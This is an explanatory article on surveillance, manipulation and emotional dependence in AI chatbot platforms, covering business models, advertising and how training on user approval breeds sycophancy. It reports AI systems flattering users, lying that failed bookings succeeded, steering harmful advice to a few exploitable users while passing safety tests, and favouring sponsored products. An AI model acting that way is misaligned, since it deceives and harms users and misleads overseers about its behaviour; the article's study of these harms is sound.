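# Surveillance, manipulation and synthetic intimacy as harms of AI platforms

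## What the three harms are and how a chatbot joins them

Surveillance, manipulation and synthetic intimacy are three harms that can arise when people confide in an AI system run by a company. The system is usually a chatbot, a program that answers messages in ordinary language. An AI platform is the service through which people talk to the AI system or see what it selects for them, and the company can change how the system behaves. All three harms can occur while the service works as designed. This separates them from intentional misuse, in which someone sets out to harm or deceive others with an AI system. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write love letters to a victim.

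### The basic terms

Surveillance means collecting, keeping or inferring information about people to know, predict or influence them. A chatbot service does this when it stores a user's remark about a missed rent payment and infers that she is short of money. The term also covers helpful uses, since the same remark might lead to better budgeting advice a month later. Whether the surveillance harms her depends largely on what else the company does with the information.

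Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. A chatbot that sets out the evidence for a flu vaccine and then recommends one is persuading. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for both reasoned argument and manipulation, though it notes that some scholars also include threats and others limit the word to rational argument. Persuasion is overt when the conversation is openly about the issue, and covert when the chatbot tries to persuade during a conversation about something else.

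Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, often by being hidden or exploiting a weakness. For example, a chatbot might tell a lonely man that it will be heartbroken if he cancels his subscription. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), distinguishes two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's ability to reason and decide. It does "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. On this view, the chatbot harms the lonely man even if he cancels anyway. The study's definition also requires the influence to be deliberate, and theorists dispute whether software can meet that condition.

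Synthetic intimacy is a sense of closeness with an AI system that simulates affection and care. For example, a user may feel missed when a chatbot writes "I thought about you today". Researchers more often use the term "artificial intimacy", but *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) notes that they rarely define it precisely. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) draws on research on human relationships to define intimacy as emotional closeness, typically with self-disclosure, help and support, shared interests, and open statements of affection. A chatbot can provide or imitate most of these. The psychologist Sherry Turkle objects that a chatbot has no consciousness and so cannot return the feeling. Many users accept that they are talking to a machine and still regard the relationship as genuine. The main worry is emotional dependence, in which a user's reliance on a chatbot for comfort becomes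 hard to reduce or displaces other relationships.

### Companion apps and general assistants

A companion app is a chatbot that people use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot for any task. The two overlap more in use than their marketing suggests. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and asked them to rank sixteen roles it might play. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" first and Replika users ranked "friend" first, but both groups ranked "advisor" high, and many Replika users also treated their companion as an assistant.

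Replika users were much more willing to admit their worst mistakes to the chatbot, but the two groups trusted its practical advice about equally. Heavy users don't represent everyone, but earlier studies that Manoli and colleagues cite found that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) traces artificial intimacy back to ELIZA, a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA mostly turned the user's own sentences into questions, yet some users said they felt understood. Replika followed in November 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has said that it grew out of a chatbot she made from a dead friend's text messages. Character.AI, which let people design characters and talk to them, opened to the public in September 2022. In October 2026 it sought a buyer for its assets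 in bankruptcy. ChatGPT came out later in 2022, at first without any memory from one chat to the next. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began to save facts that users asked it to remember in April 2024 and to draw on past chats in April 2025, and since June 2026 a more capable background process has kept a running summary of each user. General assistants have thus gained the continuity that companion apps used to advertise.

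### How a chatbot service works

The service runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model itself stores no information about a particular user between chats. For each reply, the service combines the company's instructions, any notes about the user and the conversation so far, in that order, into one long text, and the model writes what comes next.

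The company's instructions are called the system prompt, which users normally do not see. Anthropic publishes the core of its own in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which opens with facts about the product in case a user asks. The software developer Simon Willison found that this is only part of what the model receives. Claude described to him further blocks that the service adds during a chat, including notes on the memory system, and he concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished.

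Instructions can also shape a chatbot's personality. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported in August 2025 that the website of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had exposed the prompts for several of its characters, including a romantic companion called Ani. xAI's instructions describe Ani as "codependent", according to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*. If a user finds Ani clingy, it may be because xAI wrote that trait into the instructions.

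The notes about the user come from stored memory. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, lists the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it may omit details. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so a user who wants a fact removed has to delete it from each place where it is stored. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models.

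Training is slower than changing a prompt and reaches every user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with "reward signals", and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely. The signals cover accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Before a release, OpenAI tries the new model on a small number of users and checks their ratings and usage patterns. Usage data can measure engagement, which is how often and how long people use a service.

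In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in training, among other changes. The resulting model was much more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI reduced the behaviour within days by editing the system prompt, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous model.

### How one harm can lead to another

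A chatbot can link these three harms. A user who feels understood discloses more, and the service can use what they disclose to make its replies more personal. Those replies may be more persuasive and keep the user coming back, and each visit adds to the stored record.

The first half of the chain comes from social penetration theory, set out by the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor in 1973, which holds that people grow close by telling each other more things and more private things. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to chatbots, which users tell things they would not tell another person. They surveyed 303 users of companion apps and then had 110 of them talk to a plain research chatbot once a week for four weeks. Users who engaged more, and who had a stronger sense of mutual awareness with the chatbot, also reported a greater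 psychological impact. By the third week, participants had begun to see the research chatbot much as they saw their own companion. These are associations, and people who attach easily may simply disclose more to anything that responds.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the chain. They randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot and had them discuss relationship problems with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version kept nothing between sessions, another received a summary of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a questionnaire. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days. An invented user, Joan, who has just moved to a new city for work, can illustrate what this and other evidence does and does not establish.

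On Monday Joan asks a general-purpose chatbot to help with a letter to her landlord, and mentions in passing that she has quarrelled with her sister. The service stores the chat and may add the quarrel to its notes about her. OpenAI itself describes this practice.

On Tuesday she asks for ideas for a family dinner, and the reply takes the quarrel into account. This is also established, but her reaction is harder to predict. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of companion apps told interviewers that their companions made them feel seen and understood. In the five-day trial, however, people with either personalised version of the chatbot were at first less inclined to take its advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues suggest that early familiarity felt intrusive. That doesn't explain the memory group's response well, because their chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The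 researchers acknowledge in a note that the wording of its instructions may be the cause.

By Wednesday Joan feels closer to the chatbot and tells it that she is lonely. It is established that closeness and disclosure both tend to rise with repeated use. In the trial, closeness grew by 0.19 of a standard deviation per session, and self-reported depth of conversation grew by 0.12. The standard deviation is the usual spread of answers, here after allowing for differences between people. But closeness grew just as fast with the chatbot that remembered nothing. The trial also cannot show that feeling close made people disclose, or that disclosing made them feel close.

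On Thursday the chatbot brings up the loneliness, and Joan responds with details about her drinking. A chatbot's memory may draw out such details, but the evidence is inconclusive. The researchers counted an average of 3.34 personal disclosures in the memory group's transcripts and 3.04 in those of the group without personalisation, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The count rose faster from day to day with memory. Participants in the memory group did not rate their own conversations as more intimate than the others did, so if the effect is real, people may be disclosing more without noticing.

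On Friday she asks the chatbot whether to leave her job, and follows its answer. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people reported acting on a chatbot's personal advice after a single 20-minute conversation. It is possible, but not established, that a chatbot with a memory has more influence. In a task at the end of the trial, people from the memory group accepted somewhat more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations) but no more of its impossible ones. Studies of political and commercial messages disagree on whether tailoring makes them much more persuasive. Matz and colleagues found a substantial effect in 2024, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a small one in 2025.

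On Saturday Joan takes a problem to the chatbot that she would once have taken to a friend. Chatbots may displace friends in this way, but this hasn't been established. After five days, the trial's participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts, and in two of the three groups comfort with human advisers had fallen. However, everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether the chatbots caused the change.

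On Sunday the chatbot uses Joan's loneliness to sell her a more expensive subscription, and when she tries to say goodbye, its reply makes her stay. The sale is possible, but we don't know whether any company uses a chatbot this way. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues gave a model a covert goal and found that it could change beliefs and behaviour. There is some evidence for the goodbye, since one woman told the interviewers for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that a farewell conversation with her AI companion "made me second-guess everything", but a single case doesn't show how often this happens. If Joan then clicks the thumbs-up, her rating can help train the next model, which is an established practice.

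### Where opinions divide

There are four competing views on where the harm comes from. Critics of the business model say companies profit from attachment and design for it. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) summarises an argument by Muldoon and Parke, who call this condition "cruel companionship". Others offer a more technical explanation, blaming training that rewards pleasing replies, and expect better training to fix the problem. Sceptics say the harms are overstated, because the measured effects are small and the benefits are real. Others consider deliberate misuse the greater danger. In May 2025, for example, someone changed Grok's system prompt so that it took a claim of "white genocide" seriously, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

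The disagreement is partly about facts: what platforms learn about their users and who else gets that information, how far chatbots change what people believe and buy, and whether companion apps use emotional pressure to keep users. It is also about whether intimate use of chatbots leaves people better or worse off, how many come to serious harm, and which rules or design changes would help them.

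## The case that the business model causes the harm

Critics argue that surveillance, manipulation and emotional dependence result from how chatbot companies make money. If a company does better when people confide in its product and keep coming back, it has a reason to design the product to encourage both, even if no one there means harm. On this view, better AI models and more careful staff would only partly solve the problem, because pressure from investors and competitors would still favor the old design.

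### Surveillance capitalism

The argument builds on *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) by the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff. Her account begins in about 2001 with Google, which already used records of people's searches and clicks to improve its search results. Google then found that the same records could predict which ads a person would click. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data that a company collects beyond what it needs to provide its service. The company uses the surplus to predict what people will do and sells the predictions, mostly to advertisers. It can do this without handing over the data. For example, a mattress maker can pay to reach likely buyers without ever seeing their searches.

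Zuboff argues that competition then drives companies to seek more data, and more intimate data, because both improve their predictions. In her account, companies also begin to influence the behaviour they are forecasting, because the surest prediction is one they help to bring about. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) summarises surveillance capitalism, as she describes it, as a project of "behavioral modification". This last step turns a complaint about privacy into one about manipulation. It is also the hardest to prove, since a well-aimed ad may simply reach people who would have bought the product anyway.

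### From clicks to conversations

A chatbot can ask people about their plans, which a search engine has to guess from a few words. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the University of Cambridge, start from this difference in *Beware the Intention Economy*, published in December 2024. They foresee a market in which companies forecast what people will want and sell the forecast before those people decide. In an example from the university, an assistant reminds a user that she has been feeling overworked and offers to book a film they had discussed. Networks of bidders would have competed to have the assistant steer her toward them. The assistant could also adapt its wording to her vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery. Chaudhary and Penn expect the same methods to be used on voters as well as shoppers.

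In 2024 they described this market as an industry aspiration, but the early signs they cited were weak evidence. OpenAI had asked for data that express human intention, for example, and Apple had given app developers tools for predicting a user's next action. Any useful assistant has to work out what its user intends, so neither fact shows a plan to sell that information.

Companion apps fit Zuboff's account less well. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* identifies two differences. Many of these companies earn their money from users, who pay to keep the relationship going, rather than from advertisers. They also use intimate data internally, to refine the model that draws out further disclosures.

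Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, propose the name "intimacy capitalism" for this business model. A company that sells a relationship can change or end it at will, and can raise the price once the customer depends on it emotionally. Because the conversations are private, outsiders are unlikely to notice. Teo and colleagues don't measure how often companies abuse this power, and they accept that most documented interactions with companion chatbots have been harmless.

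*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) makes the harshest version of this case. It adapts the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. A lonely person turns to an app for connection, but the hours she spends there may replace time with people who could return her affection. If she ends up lonelier, she needs the app more. Muldoon and Parke call this conflict the "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which the company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. They grant that the interests of company and user partly coincide, and that not every user falls into this pattern.

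Muldoon and Parke's evidence comes mostly from marketing and users' reports. Replika's maker aimed advertisements at lonely men and at people with childhood trauma. Companion apps have sent users unrequested voice messages, presented as an intimate gesture, and charged them to listen. Muldoon and Parke also cite a study of Google Play reviews that found roughly 800 complaints that Replika had introduced sexual content uninvited and ignored requests to stop. Companion apps often charge for sexual content, so the messages may have been a sales technique. But a badly controlled model could produce the same messages, and it isn't possible to tell from the reviews which it was. Audits that record how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave are a more direct test.

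*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) bases the argument on trust rather than romance. People rely on an AI system that seems supportive while it pursues goals at odds with theirs. The resulting harms include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. The argument therefore also applies to general assistants, whose users may feel no affection for the chatbot and still take its advice.

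### What each source of income rewards

These writers tend to treat "the business model" as one thing, but chatbot companies have several sources of income, and each rewards different behaviour.

Suppose Joan, the invented user from the week of conversations above, pays a flat $20 a month. The company earns the same whether she chats for one hour or a hundred, and every extra hour adds to its computing bill. It therefore benefits when she renews, and long hours help only if they make her more likely to do so. Her disclosures also encourage renewal, because once she has told the chatbot about her sister and her drinking, a rival without that information is a poorer substitute. But subscriptions also reward usefulness, and someone who renews because the chatbot is good at spreadsheets has not suffered any of the harms at issue.

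Companies also profit from attachment more directly, by charging for features. Most companion apps are "freemium", meaning the basic version is free and users pay for extras. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* reports that the companion apps Replika and Kindroid charge for better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content. Character.AI has charged for memory, faster replies, newer models and chats without ads. The company gains most if users badly want more when they reach the limits of the free version. Muldoon and Parke call the result an "emotional upselling loop", in which the company deepens users' attachment in order to sell them more. The incentive has a limit, since users who notice the sales pitch may stop believing in the chatbot's affection.

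Advertising most clearly rewards companies for both the time users spend and what they disclose, because longer chats leave room for more ads and more revealing chats allow closer targeting. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 from subscriptions per hour of use, and that social-media-style advertising could raise this fivefold. At those rates, a person who chats for two hours a day would bring in about $1.80 a month from subscriptions, or $9 with advertising. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) argues that advertising would also lead companies to maximise the share of users who click or buy. It also warns that a model trained to meet sales or retention targets might learn to deceive people, even if nobody told it to.

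Advertisers pay for some conversations far more readily than others, so a company funded by advertising may earn nothing from two hours of talk about a bereavement. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the marketing firm SE Ranking gave ChatGPT 50,000 prompts in 20 categories, and ads appeared on between 25 and 30 per cent of the commercial ones.

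Owners who sell a company, or shares in it, earn more if it has what buyers expect to be valuable later. Large numbers of devoted users can raise the price before they bring in any profit. A buyer who mainly wants the company's engineers or technology has less reason to pay for its users.

The critics' case is weakest for sales to businesses and developers. A law firm that licenses an assistant to check contracts gains nothing if its staff grow fond of it. However, a company that charges developers by the amount of text its model processes earns more when a companion app built on that model keeps people talking.

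### Advertising in and from chatbots

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has come closest to Zuboff's original pattern. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see on its services. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. The company said it would not target ads using conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Users could opt out only by avoiding the AI features. At first the change did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Because the ads appear outside the chat, users may never connect them to what they told the AI.

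In ChatGPT, ads appear with the conversation itself. OpenAI introduced them in February 2026 for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the launch terms, which said OpenAI would match ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to ads. Advertisers would receive only totals, such as views or clicks, and not chats, memories or personal details. John Battelle, a veteran technology writer, objected that OpenAI would still target people personally and would lease their data in aggregate rather than sell it. Zuboff describes Google's business the same way, so keeping chats from advertisers does little to answer her criticism.

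OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a system separate from the one that generates answers turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, which it uses to find matching ads. A language model also interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. The ads then compete in an auction, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes from OpenAI's documents. The auction considers both the bid and how well an ad suits the context and intent of the conversation. It is a "second-price" auction, in which the winner's price depends on the runner-up's bid. Advertisers can pay for each display or for each click.

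This is much closer to the market that Chaudhary and Penn foresaw than anything they could point to in 2024. Advertisers now bid on intentions that a machine has inferred from a conversation. The web-traffic firm Similarweb found that 83 per cent of the queries that triggered ChatGPT ads would not have triggered an ordinary keyword ad, according to PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (2026). But the most alarming part of their forecast was that the chatbot itself would steer the user towards the purchase, and it does not do so if the separation holds. The separation matters because models tend to comply when a company steers them. In work that *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines, Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle instruction to favour it.

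Accounts differ on what information ChatGPT uses to choose ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that ads depend on the current topic and not on past chats or memories. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, describes three options in the privacy policy for the European Union. Personalised ads use past chats and require consent. Generic ads, the only mode that fits Pogorelec's description, use the current chat, location, time of day and device type. The third option is a free version without ads but with further restrictions.

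OpenAI also says it keeps ads out of emotionally vulnerable and sensitive conversations (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). If the filter works, Joan would see no ad beside her message about being lonely. The stated policy leaves open whether that message could help select a personalised ad beside a later chat about holidays. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four changes to the ad rules between March and August.

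Critics expect commercial pressure to weaken such limits. OpenAI began selling ads by the click in April, which lets advertisers compare its results with those of Google and Meta. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, argues that if ChatGPT's ads perform worse, OpenAI will have to change the product until they perform better. Advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertising is still far from paying for ChatGPT, however. A Reuters report from February, cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), put OpenAI's expected spending on computing at around $600 billion through 2030. A critic can take the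 gap between ad revenue and costs as a measure of the pressure to sell more ads.

Google and Microsoft show ads in their AI search products and assistants, while Anthropic has promised that its chatbot Claude will carry no ads or product placements and that advertisers will not influence its answers. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) detected third-party advertising services on 12 of the 20 chatbots it examined, so advertising companies may also learn about chatbot users without buying ads.

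### Whether engagement pays

The main objection is that engagement often loses money. Subscribers can cancel, and when everyone pays a flat price, the heaviest users cost the most to serve. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected.

Defenders of the business-model view reply that investors pay for growth and data long before a company makes a profit. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), following Zuboff, notes that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion while it was losing $13.5 billion a year. It attributes that valuation to the expected value of exclusive access to billions of people's behavioural data. Character.AI's history offers some support too. In 2024, two years before the bankruptcy, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's technology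 and hired its founders. People who build an engaging product can therefore make a lot of money from it even if the company later fails.

The reply shows that a company can have reason to pursue engagement at a loss. Its argument about data is weaker, because investors in OpenAI may have been counting on subscriptions, business customers or more capable models, and Google's deal was for technology and people. The theory also risks becoming impossible to test if both profits and losses count as confirmation. A fairer test would compare versions of the same chatbot that earn money in different ways. If ChatGPT prolonged conversations more on its ad-supported plans than on its ad-free ones, with the model and the type of user held constant, the critics would have strong evidence.

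The timing is also a problem for the part of the case that rests on advertising. OpenAI released its sycophantic model in April 2025, ten months before ChatGPT carried an ad. Critics can answer that a company competing for users has reason to please them however it is paid. But OpenAI later retired GPT-4o despite protests from the many users who had grown attached to it, and a company that made its money from attachment would probably have kept it. Teo and colleagues add that a chatbot can seem human without anyone designing it to, because it learned from human language. If so, some attachment would arise under any business model, and the company's finances would mainly affect whether it discourages that attachment or charges for it.

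## The case that training is at fault and can be repaired

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, trace manipulation to the way chatbots are trained. Companies train them partly on what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattery, false reassurance or encouragement to do something rash. A model can therefore become manipulative without anyone at the company wanting it to. On this view, a better training objective could remove the behaviour, whatever the company's business model.

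### How approval turns into flattery

Companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company collects judgements of a chatbot's replies, either from paid raters who compare two answers to the same question or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It uses those judgements to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how much people will like a reply. Training then favours replies the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer agreement, the reward model gives agreement a higher score, and the chatbot agrees more.

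Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed the final step mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They treat sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has revealed. In their idealised version of training, each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly the company optimises for reward.

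As an invented example, suppose Joan writes that antibiotics will cure her flu, and before this training the model would agree with her 30 per cent of the time. If agreeing replies score 0.5 more than correcting ones and β is 4, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^2, or about 7.4, and the model then agrees 76 per cent of the time. If correcting replies score 0.5 more instead, agreement drops to about 5 per cent. The same procedure can therefore cause the fault or repair it, depending on which replies score higher.

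Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and rarer on the others.

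Raters may reward a wrong answer because it feels kinder, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ChatGPT users do with the thumbs buttons, but they did not test this.

### Why training can single out a few users

A model that flatters everyone will annoy the users who want honest answers, but one that can tell users apart avoids this by flattering only those who prefer it. Of 100 hypothetical users, 98 approve of an honest reply with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.6. The other two approve of an honest reply with probability 0.3 and a flattering one with probability 0.95. If the model sends each user one reply, the expected number of approvals is as follows.

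| What the model does | Approvals from the 98 | Approvals from the 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 78.4 | 0.6 | 79.0 |
| Flatters everyone | 58.8 | 1.9 | 60.7 |
| Flatters only the two | 78.4 | 1.9 | 80.3 |

Training for approval therefore favours a model that tells the two groups apart. The gain is only 1.3 approvals per hundred users, so a company that watched the average would see a slightly better product. The model doesn't have to identify the two users perfectly. It loses 0.2 approvals for each ordinary user it flatters by mistake, so it could wrongly flatter six of them and still get more approvals than if it were honest with everyone. But it needs some clue to who the two are, because without one it would get more approvals by being honest with everyone. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has more of these clues.

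Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this pattern in a working model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it further in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, and the researchers then trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some users were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and others were undecided about a risky step. A third group wanted to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and a fourth asked about politics.

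Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful behaviour in users who wanted encouragement. It told people that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks when undecided users asked for advice, and agreed strongly with extreme political opinions.

In these first runs every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for conversations that resemble therapy. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users exploitable and gave the model a short description of each user's character. Even when just 2 per cent were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

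### Which repairs failed

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed standard safety-training examples into each round, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

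Common tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the manipulation. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the manipulative model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour, so a company that relied on the tests could believe it had solved the problem.

The study cannot show how many real people would reward harmful advice, because the researchers told the simulated users how to react. They judged that a trial with real users would be very costly and might be unethical. But they cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on real raters' judgements led models to mislead them about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

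A more direct repair would change the score. In the example with 100 users, the company could subtract a penalty from the score of every flattering reply. Any penalty above 0.65 would make honesty the better choice even with the two exploitable users. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, so that the model keeps as much as possible of what it otherwise learned. They have not tried it in a full training run, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score made replies less sycophantic.

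The penalty requires a reliable way to detect flattery, which can be as subtle as leaving out an inconvenient fact. A model trained to score well may also learn forms of flattery that the detector misses, much as the booking model learned a form of manipulation that the filter missed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, shows how a similar failure can reach the public. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. One commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called this "paper thin". OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

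OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began undoing it on the 27th. OpenAI says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Besides adding the thumbs-up signal, the update made better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up signal.

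Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' positive response. User approval had therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

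### What flattery does to people's judgement

Users like flattery, but it can harm them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, thousands of personal questions and descriptions of questionable conduct. The models endorsed the user's actions or plans 49 per cent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing posts whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases.

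The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or challenged them. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, than those with the chatbot that challenged them. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50 per cent after sycophantic advice.

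Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to go back for advice. Some called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". Neither giving the replies a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that the advice came from an AI system reduced the effect on their judgement. A company that trains on ratings like these will tend to make its next model more sycophantic.

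The experiments compared approval with disapproval, with no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. They also measured people's intentions just after the advice, and intentions to apologise may fade. The ratings give the repair view some support, because participants liked the honest chatbot only a little less. This suggests that a company could give up flattery and keep most of its users' approval.

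More recent figures come from Anthropic's study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quoted in May 2026. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all the conversations, but 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

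Cheng and colleagues chose disputes in which the user was in the wrong, while Anthropic looked at ordinary requests and judged its own product, so these figures do not show that sycophancy has fallen from 51 per cent to 9. The differences between topics are more informative. A company can train a model to get arithmetic right by checking the answers, but it cannot check advice about a marriage or a faith in the same way, so people's approval counts for more. That fits the training explanation, though users may also argue harder about these subjects, or Claude may simply be more deferential about religion.

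### When the chatbot changes what the user wants

Most proposed repairs assume that users already know what they want and that training should serve it better. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that a long relationship with a chatbot changes both what people want and how they judge the chatbot. Suppose a user would have found constant praise cloying in her first week but gives it a thumbs-up after a year. Her rating now partly reflects how the chatbot has changed her taste.

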